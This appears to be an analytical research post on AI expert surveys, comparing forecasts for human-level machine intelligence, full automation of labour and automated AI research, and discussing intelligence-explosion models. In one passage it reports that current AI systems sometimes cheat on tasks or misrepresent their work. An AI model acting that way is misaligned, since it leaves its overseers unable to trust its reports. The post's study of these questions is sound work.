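The public data allow some direct checks on individuals. Everyone in the FAOL group was asked about single jobs as well as all jobs together, and none of them should have dated any job after all jobs. The 2016 answers from Asia put AI researcher almost five years after all occupations. Averaging coherent answers cannot produce that order, so at least one person's answers must have been incoherent, unless the difference comes from people who answered one question and skipped the other. Skipping is a real possibility, because in 2023 respondents skipped the AI-researcher question more often than any other when it fixed the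 probabilities and asked for years. About one in ten of those who saw it in that format left it blank.

Averages from the 2023 survey suggest that most of the FAOL group treated "the last job" and "all jobs" as nearly the same date. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the most extreme answers) was 32 years earlier than in 2022 for the last job and 38 years earlier for all jobs, compared with 12 years earlier for HLMI. This is only weak support, because the margins of error are wide, at roughly 5 to 59 years for the last job and 13 to 62 for all jobs.

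The mathematics problem allows a better test. Respondents in 2023 estimated dates for narrow tasks regardless of which of the two milestones they were asked about. About six in ten answered the HLMI question, so roughly 150 of the 250 people who dated the unsolved problem should also have dated HLMI. Their answers would show whether individuals really expect this one task to be achieved later than HLMI, which covers every task, or whether the three-year difference arose because slightly different people answered each question. The preprint does not report this comparison or the one between single jobs and all jobs, but both would be easy to run on the public answers. The existing data cannot be used to compare HLMI with the AI researcher job in this way, because no one answered both questions.

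### Are occupations more than tasks?

Grace and colleagues introduced FAOL in their 2017 paper as a "logically similar question" to HLMI. In their preprint on the 2023 wave, they reason that an occupation is a complex task, a set of tasks, or something closely connected with one of these. Achieving HLMI therefore "seems to either imply having already achieved FAOL, or suggest being close", so the gap between the answers surprises them. To the extent that both questions are about the same event, they regard the gap as a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers. According to Portfolio, the researchers still found the reason unclear after the fourth wave, and suggested that the different definitions and questions might be part of it.

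They also conclude that if seemingly unimportant changes of wording can move the answers this much, even the pooled answer to any particular question may be a poor guide to the truth. That applies to the AI-researcher date as much as to the other two.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but it misstates the HLMI question that respondents read. It uses the wording of Müller and Bostrom's older, weaker definition, under which the gap would not be a contradiction.

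The strongest reply to the charge of contradiction is one that Grace and colleagues raise themselves, when they write that the relationship between tasks and occupations "is debatable". On this view a job is more than the list of things a worker does. A machine might be better than any researcher at reviewing the literature, writing the code, running the experiment and drafting the paper, when someone hands it each of these as a separate assignment. It might still be unable to run a two-year project in which Tuesday's result changes what Wednesday's assignment ought to be. If $C_k$ is the date at which machines can hold job $k$ together in this way, then

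$$T_{\text{job } k} = \max\left( \max_{i \in k} T_i ,\; C_k \right),$$

and a late $C_k$ can push the job past HLMI without any contradiction. The earlier inequality fails because the job is no longer made only of tasks.

This reading would explain the forecasts for AI researcher, surgeon and FAOL. It also fits the rest of the questionnaire, where every narrow task is an assignment with a clear end. A respondent who is thinking of tasks like folding laundry or building a payment website might well read "every task" as "every assignment like these".

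One problem with this reply is that employers also pay people to hold a project together. The definition of HLMI covers "every task" and sets no limit on length, so a respondent has to read the exception into it. At HLMI, machines would also be better than anyone at assignments such as "decide what this project should do next week" and "check whether last week's plan still makes sense". A machine that could do those in sequence would be close to running the project. It is hard to see why the remaining step should take 69 years, the lag needed for the reply to explain the whole gap in 2023. Respondents also did not seem to think that whole jobs are always so hard to automate, since they expected machines to be able to do the whole job of a retail salesperson long before HLMI.

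The reply does not resolve the contradiction over the mathematics problem, which is a task by any definition. That contradiction is small and has a loophole, so someone defending the answers can leave it unresolved.

If the reply is right, the respondents do not contradict themselves, but their HLMI date of 2047 is only when machines would beat people at every separate task, leaving out the work of combining those tasks. That is a weaker achievement than most readers have in mind when they hear "human-level AI", and weaker than Grace and colleagues meant to define. To ask whether machines will take over AI research before they can do everything people do at work, one would have to use FAOL as the measure. FAOL includes AI research by definition, so AI research cannot be automated after it.

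## The view that AI research will be automated first

Many people who build or study the most advanced AI systems expect machines to take over AI research long before most other jobs. They think AI companies will hand most of their own research to machines within a few years, and that these automated researchers will then build systems that outdo people at everything else. On this view, automated research would produce human-level AI, whereas ESPAI respondents expect HLMI to arrive before AI research is automated.

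Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI research and development (AI R&D) "may well be automated before most other work". The 22 authors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. AI R&D is mainly digital, and much of it has clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals, and AI companies know more about their own work, and have more data on it, than anyone else does.

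Defenders of the late dates make the opposite claim about feedback, that researchers wait a long time to learn whether an idea has worked. Each claim is true of part of the job. A machine that rewrites training code to run faster can measure the result in minutes, but testing a new way of training models may take weeks of computing, and more to find out whether it still works in a much larger model.

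The claim is also weaker than "AI research comes first", because "may well" doesn't specify a probability and "most other work" allows for some jobs to be automated earlier.

### From automated research to everything else

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own measurements, in which AI systems completed 1% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long R&D projects by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI R&D within a few years. They also acknowledge that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

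The step from there to AI that outdoes people generally depends on a feedback loop, in which better AI does better research and so produces still better AI. The strength of the loop depends on a quantity that Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or $r$. In a simple model, software gets $r$ times as many doublings in quality as the total research effort behind it. Once machines do all the research, the research workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software, $S$, and the growth rate of $S$ is

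$$g \propto S^{\,1 - 1/r} .$$

If $r$ is 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If $r$ is 1.5, the exponent is one third, so a thousandfold improvement in software makes further progress ten times as fast. If $r$ is 0.8, the exponent is minus one quarter, and a sixteenfold improvement halves the rate.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They warn that the data are limited and the models simplified. Shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months could slow this acceleration.

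Most of these obstacles would change how long it takes to get from automated research to AI that outdoes people at everything. They would not change which comes first, because the loop reaches full strength only after machines have taken over the research. The gap might be a year or two if $r$ is high, and could be far longer if $r$ is below 1.

ESPAI's AI-researcher question covers the whole job, so the tasks that resist automation matter more. A respondent who expected machines to do 95% of AI research by 2028 and the last 5% after 2050 would agree with Chan and colleagues about the next few years but still give a late date in the survey.

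### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, the most detailed record of how researchers picture the automation of AI research.

Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and about 14% accepted, which is close to ESPAI's response rate in 2023. But ESPAI invites conference authors whatever their subject, whereas Field and colleagues looked for people with some connection to the topic. Seven participants came from Google Scholar searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight from workshops at machine learning conferences, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a training programme in AI safety research that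 also funded the study. To widen the range of opinion, the interviewers asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

Seven of the 25 worked at what the study calls frontier AI companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and another four used to work at one. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

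Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered 14 core questions. The interviewers first asked how participants expected AI to speed up AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, and what milestones might signal one. They also asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year. Later questions covered whether companies would release such systems or keep them for their own use, what the risks were, and whether governments should set limits. In the core questions, the interviewers did not ask for a date or ask whether AI would automate research before or after matching people at everything else.

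The interviewers also used a loose definition, telling participants to think of AI systems able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". A coding assistant arguably met that standard in 2025. Someone could expect such systems very soon and still think the occupation of AI researcher, as ESPAI defines it, would last until 2100.

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, which Field and colleagues divide into stages. AI first makes researchers faster, mainly by writing code, while people still check the work. It then handles parts of research projects on its own while people set the direction. In the last stage it runs complete research cycles, and one professor expected companies to remove people from the process because they would slow it down. A researcher at a frontier company thought the gap between stages was small, because a model that is very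 good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D".

On this path, AI does not need to match surgeons, or even office workers in general, before it automates research. This is the best support the interviews give to the research-first view, but it is indirect, because the interviewers asked people to describe the automation of research, not to say whether it would come before or after other events.

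Participants disagreed about what happens once AI becomes an autonomous developer, and about how hard it will be to reach that point. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was judging ideas, since AI can already produce plenty. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while machine learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data. A professor who pictured AI research as a very large search over design choices saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

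If AI research is mostly a matter of carrying out experiments, machines could automate it soon, well before work that needs hands or a face-to-face presence. If it depends on telling good ideas from bad ones, which even experts with decades of experience find difficult, then judging ideas could be among the last things machines learn to do.

### What "20 of 25" refers to

In the interviews, 20 of the 25 participants identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but this does not show whether they expected it to happen before human-level AI. The most common reason for concern, raised in 18 interviews, was that faster AI progress would make every other risk from AI worse. Someone could hold this view whether they expected automated AI research before or after human-level AI. Calling the risk urgent does suggest that participants thought automation might come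 fairly soon, but people can also call a distant event urgent if preparing for it takes a long time.

Press coverage made the result sound stronger. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the 25 said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues wrote only that all but two were comfortable discussing the idea, or at least speculating about it, as though it were the natural consequence of automating AI research. Sixteen of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth.

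The authors also acknowledge that the sample was not random and that one person devised the categories for the answers, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. They used Anthropic's Claude to classify participants' positions for the charts. They present the results as explanations of why researchers hold their views and make no claim about a consensus.

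Field and colleagues describe an earlier study, from 2024, in which David Owen of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, interviewed eight researchers about the kinds of work within AI R&D and when AI might be able to do them. In another earlier interview study, Jared Leibowich and colleagues asked five researchers what would hold back progress in a hypothetical scenario where AI had fully automated AI R&D. Both samples are too small to show much about what the field as a whole believes.

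### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a much larger group for numerical forecasts. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have done unusually well in past forecasting tournaments. The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see how individuals change their minds.

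The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI R&D. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the questions were designed to find out what panelists thought of the idea that AI improving AI would cause an explosion of capabilities. The published results cover things that might change if it did:

- The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (a forecast that progress overtook almost at once).
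- The median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies through 2040.
- The median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in late 2025.
- The median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 there would be three companies worth at least $10 billion with five or fewer full-time employees.

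None of these gives a date for automated AI research. The hiring forecast seems closest to the subject, since a company with automated researchers would need fewer junior staff. But it predicts a share of new hires, which could stay at 7% even if a company cut its hiring from ten thousand people a year to ten.

Panelists gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

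The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and put the date at 2047.

These dates are too early as overall estimates because they leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Multiplying the figures gives a chance of about 40% by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

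According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. ESPAI's date of 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and the panel's date of 2050 was also 24 years away in 2026.

AI research is a primarily non-physical occupation, so the panel's definition of AGI includes it. To count as AGI, a system would have to beat a 90th-percentile AI researcher on at least 90% of the job's tasks. AI must therefore be able to do most AI research tasks by the time AGI arrives, but the panel's answers do not show whether that happens in 2030 or in the same year as AGI.

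The eighth wave included one forecast about technical work. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. Those dates are about 20 years before the same groups' dates for AGI, so panelists expect AI to master some substantial technical tasks long before it masters every office job. Eight-hour software tasks still fall far short of choosing a research direction and following it for a year.

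Two other exercises involving the institute are relevant to whether AI research is automated first, but neither answers the question. The panel has forecast a "rapid progress" scenario that, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes it, combines very fast research with other superhuman abilities. Forecasters have to judge the scenario as a whole, so their answers cannot show which part would come first. In a smaller pilot with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to speed up. For a central question in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), they assumed that AI would match top human researchers on various AI R&D tasks by 2027, then estimated the chance of a more than threefold acceleration. Because the question assumes that research is automated early, the answers are not evidence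 that it will be.

### ESPAI's questions about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts has also asked its respondents about the feedback loop, in three questions that the surveys keep separate from the questions about dates.

In one survey question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists and estimate the chance that machine intelligence then makes global technological progress dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. In Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper, the median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. In another question, respondents estimate the chance that machines become vastly better than people at all professions after HLMI. The median in 2016 was 10% within two years and 50% within thirty. In the 2022 survey, the thirty-year median for this question had risen to 60%, while the one for technological progress was still 80%.

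Neither question can test whether AI research will be automated before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI already covers every task in AI research, so the answers are about what happens after both have been achieved.

A low probability of dramatic acceleration in the two years after HLMI is hard to interpret. A respondent might give one because they think progress never speeds up much. But a respondent who holds the research-first view in its strongest form might also give one, because they think machines will automate AI research five years before HLMI and the acceleration will already have happened.

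In the remaining question, which does not mention high-level machine intelligence, respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In 2016, 12% chose "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". The median respondent in 2022 chose "about even", and in 2023 a majority chose "about even" or higher.

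These answers are more relevant to the research-first view than the other two sets because they concern the mechanism behind it, but they do not establish an order. The argument is conditional, so a respondent can accept it without expecting AI to do nearly all R&D at any particular time. It also covers R&D in every field, including drug trials and aircraft design, not only AI research. If machines did all of that, the world might already be close to HLMI.

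### Forecasts for both events

Two recent sources give the same respondents' dates for both AI improving itself and human-level AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, gives the results of a poll that the online publication Cybernews ran in October 2026 among 103 researchers who had published on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement.

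| | AGI | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Already exists | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 21.4% |
| Never | 3.9% | 2.9% |

The first two rows add up to 46.6% for AGI and 47.6% for recursive self-improvement, a difference of one person among the 103 respondents. As a group, the researchers therefore expected the two at about the same time, though individuals could have put them years apart in either direction. The poll is small, and its definition of self-improvement requires only that the AI system contributes to its successor, which is easier to achieve than automating the occupation.

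The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive before "top-expert-dominating AI". The first milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without any AI. The second is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published forecasts for both in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The forecasters all think the first will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that the second arrives before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

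The order follows partly from the definitions, since AI that can automate all white-collar work can automate AI research. The forecasters also expect the interval between the two to be short. Several of their estimates come from extending recent trends, which gives dates for the superhuman researcher between about July 2027 and mid-2028.

The main reason for the early dates was a new METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to imply that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. Such an unlikely result is a reason to change the forecast but also to trust the model less, and they say they reached no firm conclusion about where it went wrong. They published quickly and warned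 of possible errors.

These forecasters expect much faster progress than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's median expert gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, after allowing for the possibility that it never arrives this century. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of reaching a more demanding milestone before 2028. The two groups disagree less about whether AI research is automated first than about whether the feedback loop is about to start.

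### Lab staff and conference authors

Much of the disagreement is between researchers at frontier companies and academics. In interviews by Field and colleagues, the company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Every interviewee at a frontier company reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself, while academics said their colleagues rarely thought about it.

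Lab staff have seen systems that outsiders have not, and this advantage may grow. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One researcher who had left a frontier company said that people inside had seen several years of objections turn out to be false. If that experience is why they expect early automation, their forecasts deserve extra weight.

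Lab staff may also be more confident than academics because of who chooses to work at the labs. Participants at the labs told Field and colleagues that strong believers often leave universities to join them. This would make lab staff more confident even if working at a lab taught them nothing new. Comparing the two groups at one moment cannot show whether the difference comes from what people learn at the labs or from who joins them. The four former lab researchers had mixed views. Confidence might depend on being inside a lab, or doubters might be more likely to leave, but four people are too few to tell.

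Some of the more skeptical participants also pointed out that the labs answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that he now believes we are living in the time when AI research will be automated end to end. He calls this a reluctant view, but as a co-founder of Anthropic he stands to gain if investors share it.

Money does not explain everything that lab staff say, however. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed in July 2026, says that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development across the industry, which people who only wanted to raise the value of their shares would be unlikely to do. The statement does not specify whether AI research will be automated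 before or after any other event, and its signatories chose to sign, so they may not represent lab staff as a whole.

Participants described an academic culture in which skepticism is seen as a sign of competence, and one PhD student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion risks making a researcher look like "a bit of a crackpot". Academics might therefore give later dates in public than they privately expect, though ESPAI's anonymous questionnaire should reduce this effect.

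Location may matter as well as employer. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and described Chinese AI companies as focused on applications. One professor's impression is weak evidence, but it could help explain why respondents educated in Asia in ESPAI's 2016 survey expected HLMI much earlier than North Americans did, yet gave a similar date for the automation of AI researchers' work. Someone who expects capable machines without expecting them to speed up AI research has no particular reason to think that research will be automated early.

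ESPAI's great advantage is that it surveyed thousands of people from a defined list, while the interviews covered 25 people, most of whom were already interested in the subject. But the people on ESPAI's list know less about unreleased systems, and few of them have thought extensively about when AI will surpass people. The late date for AI research therefore comes from a broad group that has mostly not studied the question, while the early date comes mainly from a narrow group that has studied it closely and tends to share colleagues, employers and assumptions.

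Outsiders can do little to check what the narrow group sees. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to write the report that moved the AI Futures forecasts. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

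Publishing the data might not end the argument either. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on an expert workshop, concludes that experts disagree because they start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works. Someone who thinks research is mostly execution sees an increase in the share of code written by AI as the start of a feedback loop, while someone who thinks the hard part is choosing what to try sees the bottleneck moving to the people who make those choices.

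## Why "every task" and "every occupation" got such different dates

Respondents were randomly assigned to the HLMI group or the job group, so a difference in the questions must have caused the gap of decades between their answers. But the questions differ in several ways, and the random assignment cannot show which difference mattered. If wording or order caused the gap, the late date for "AI researcher" is a poor guide to what respondents believe about their own job. If respondents see something in jobs that a set of tasks leaves out, the late date is a real forecast.

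In their preprint, Grace and colleagues offer four possible causes: an instruction that only one group read, the sequence of job questions, respondents thinking about physical work only when a question mentions occupations, and respondents thinking about adoption instead of feasibility. In the journal version, they keep the first two, drop the others, and add that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the researchers do. They endorse none of these explanations. A former AI Impacts employee discusses similar ones in a LessWrong post, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, and finds none completely satisfactory, though several could be at work together.

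The 2016 medians are the most useful data for comparing the causes. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports them separately from the pooled forecasts. The first column of figures comes from the fixed-probabilities format and the other two from the fixed-years format.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
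| Truck driver | 10 | 75% | 95% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% | 10% |
| A job named as among the last | 100 | 0% | 3.5% |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 40 | 10% | 30% within 40 years |

In the first column, the AI-researcher date is only ten years after the HLMI date, while the date for all occupations is fifty years after it. The pooled dates are further apart because they also include the other half's later answers and the "never" answers. A cause that moves FAOL by half a century may therefore move the AI-researcher date much less, or not at all.

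### The missing instruction about disruption

Only the HLMI group was told to assume no major disruption to science, so it could ignore the chance of a world war or a ban on AI research. The job group had to allow for that chance, which would make every date in the job block later, including the one for AI researcher.

The 2023 forecasts gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and HLMI about 30%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, it would have to prevent full automation in about two-thirds of the futures in which machines would otherwise be able to do every task by then. The former employee points out that COVID did not set AI back by decades, and doubts that nuclear war or a much worse pandemic is likely enough on this timescale.

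The 2016 answers about truck drivers are another problem for this explanation. Without having read the instruction, respondents gave truck driving a 95% chance of being automatable within 50 years and AI research a 10% chance. If a disruption explained the 10% figure, it would have to come after machines could drive trucks and, almost certainly, before they could do AI research.

The explanation also requires respondents to have noticed that a sentence was missing, or at least to have thought about disruption unprompted. Other surveys suggest that the exact wording of a definition matters little. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey that reworded the HLMI definition and got a 50% year of 2060, not significantly different from the 2058 it cites for the 2016 survey. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* also found similar results with ESPAI's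 definition and a different one in a pilot with members of the American public. Neither study varied the sentence about disruption. AI Impacts could test the explanation by adding that sentence to the job questions for half of the respondents, but Grace and colleagues report no such test.

### Four jobs and the hardest one

Respondents may have had a distant year in mind when they reached the FAOL question, because they had just estimated dates for four jobs and then for one they expected to be among the last automated. The 2016 medians are consistent with this, at 100 years away for the job they had just named and 90 years away for all occupations.

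AI Impacts concluded in 2016 that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts. But the job questions also left out the instruction about disruption and referred to occupations instead of tasks, so the data don't show which of these differences changed the forecasts.

Examples can change estimates a lot. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave probabilities of extinction from AI that were almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, on the survey's methods, adds that the question also asked for answers as "1 in X", and that she knows of only one study that found this effect. Those respondents were also judging tiny probabilities, which people find unusually hard.

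Toby Walsh's 2017 survey is some evidence against this explanation. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, respondents judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The AI experts put about 31 of them at risk, yet their median date for HLMI was 2061, the same as ESPAI's pooled date in 2016. If they classified the jobs before dating HLMI, thinking about many jobs did not push their forecasts into the next century. But Walsh did not ask them to pick out the hardest job, and that step may be what leads to later dates.

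Naming a hardest job cannot explain the late date for AI researcher, because respondents dated AI researcher first. Only the other three jobs could have influenced that answer. If respondents anchored on the 10 to 30 years they had given for those jobs, they would have dated AI researcher too early. But having just said that machines would soon replace shop workers, they could also have exaggerated the contrast and dated AI researcher too late. To find out whether either happened, AI Impacts would have to ask some respondents about AI researcher alone.

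Asking for the hardest job may also have made the FAOL answers better, since the date of FAOL depends on that job. The HLMI group was not asked to name the hardest task first. If it had been, it would probably have given later dates, and the HLMI date might have fallen after the date for automating the job of AI researcher. In that case, the published order would come from an HLMI date that is too early.

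The public data allow a partial test, which the former employee proposes but does not run. By his or her account, the HLMI group dated four randomly chosen narrow tasks before dating HLMI. Six of the 39 tasks in 2023 had forecasts more than ten years away, so the chance of drawing at least one of them was

$$1 - \binom{33}{4} \Big/ \binom{39}{4} \approx 50\% .$$

Of the 1,714 people who gave a date for HLMI, roughly half should therefore have seen at least one hard task, and the other half none. If those who saw a hard task gave later dates, respondents were judging "every task" by the examples they were shown.

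### Physical work and adoption

The suggestions that respondents had physical work or adoption in mind come from AI Impacts' own trials of the questions. Grace describes asking people to take the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. These interviews are the closest thing to direct evidence of how people read the questions, but Grace and colleagues do not report how many testers misread them or in what way. Grace's October 2025 *FAQ* does not discuss the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

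The dates for specific jobs mostly don't fit the explanation that respondents pictured tasks as mental work and occupations as including manual work. That would have put manual jobs late and desk jobs early. Of the four jobs, truck driver and retail salesperson, which both involve physical work, got the earliest dates, and AI researcher got the latest. The jobs respondents named as the last to be automated also leaned towards computing and science. The explanation would also require robots to lag behind software by more than 50 years, even with highly capable AI helping to design them. It may account for some of the FAOL date, because Epoch AI found nurses and therapists among the jobs respondents named as the last to be automated in 2022. It should hardly affect the date for AI researchers, who work mostly at a computer.

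Adoption is a slightly better explanation. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without workers, and someone who skimmed the definition could easily have missed the words "could be built". That person would add years for regulation, customers who prefer people and employers who are slow to change. Respondents in 2022 also named politicians and chief executives among the last jobs to be automated, which suggests that some were thinking about whom the public would accept.

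Slow adoption would delay the automation of some jobs much more than others. On Bayesian Investor Blog (2017), a writer puzzled by the 2016 results gives the example of New Jersey, where the law kept attendants pumping petrol for decades after most drivers elsewhere did it themselves. The writer doubts that machine learning researchers had such jobs in mind. Truck driving is regulated, and surgery even more so, but AI companies could automate their own research without asking a regulator or a customer. If respondents were forecasting adoption, they should have given AI researcher a date close to when they expected its automation to be feasible. Adoption might therefore explain the late date for FAOL, but it is a poor explanation for the late date for AI researcher.

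The missing disruption instruction and adoption are unlikely to explain the same person's answers, because a respondent would have to read carefully to notice the missing instruction but carelessly to take adoption into account. AI Impacts could measure the effect of adoption by asking for both a feasibility date and an adoption date for each job. Grace and colleagues report no survey wave that did this.

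### Unpacking and the conjunction fallacy

Psychologists have found that people judge an event differently when they see its parts. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended, and gave a higher figure. The added detail made a better story, although it could only make the event less likely. As in ESPAI, each forecaster saw only one version.

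A machine that can do "every task" must meet all of thousands of requirements. A respondent who judges whether such a machine sounds plausible by 2050, without lowering the probability for each requirement, will date HLMI too early.

Unpacking has a related effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Naming the possibilities brought to mind some that people had overlooked. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans also found in 2004 that people expected a job such as holiday shopping to take longer if they first listed its steps.

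After estimating when surgeons, AI researchers and the hardest job they can think of could be automated, respondents have several ways in mind that automation could remain incomplete, and should find it more likely that at least one job will not be automated. This makes the FAOL date later, while the conjunction fallacy makes the HLMI date earlier, so both effects widen the gap in the direction the survey found.

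The effect on the AI researcher question is less direct. The question names the job without listing its parts, but respondents can easily fill them in from daily experience. They would then be comparing a detailed picture of their own work with a vague picture of "every task". A more detailed HLMI question would probably produce later dates for HLMI and leave those for AI researcher roughly unchanged.

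More detail does not always improve an estimate. In the 1994 study, the separate estimates for unnatural deaths added up to 53%, and the estimates for all deaths added up to 126%. The true dates could therefore fall between the HLMI and FAOL answers.

Research on jobs also suggests that work looks harder to automate when researchers examine its parts. In a 2013 study reviewed by Epoch AI, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers whether 70 whole occupations could be automated and extended the answers to the rest of the economy. They put about half of US employment at high risk. Melanie Arntz and colleagues later took account of the tasks that individual workers do and found only 9% at high risk across the rich countries of the OECD, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the studies cover different countries. ESPAI's HLMI question, which is about tasks, got an earlier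 date than its questions about jobs. This is consistent with the pattern because the HLMI question lists no tasks and the job questions are more detailed.

None of these psychological studies tested forecasts about AI, and Grace and colleagues report no ESPAI wave in which only some respondents saw a list of tasks just before the HLMI question.

### What a job holds besides its tasks

The remaining explanation is that respondents really think jobs include things that tasks leave out, such as choosing goals, coordinating with other people and taking responsibility when things go wrong. This would give AI researchers a late automation date and truck drivers an early one, as in the survey. Of the six causes, only this one would mean that the late date reflects what respondents believe about research itself.

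Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level ability at the tasks it studies, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. People thinking concretely about tasks they knew well still gave answers that implied an early date, which is indirect evidence against the idea that detail alone makes forecasts late. However, the calculation assumes steady progress, and each respondent judged only one area, so it is weak evidence about when the last area will reach human level.

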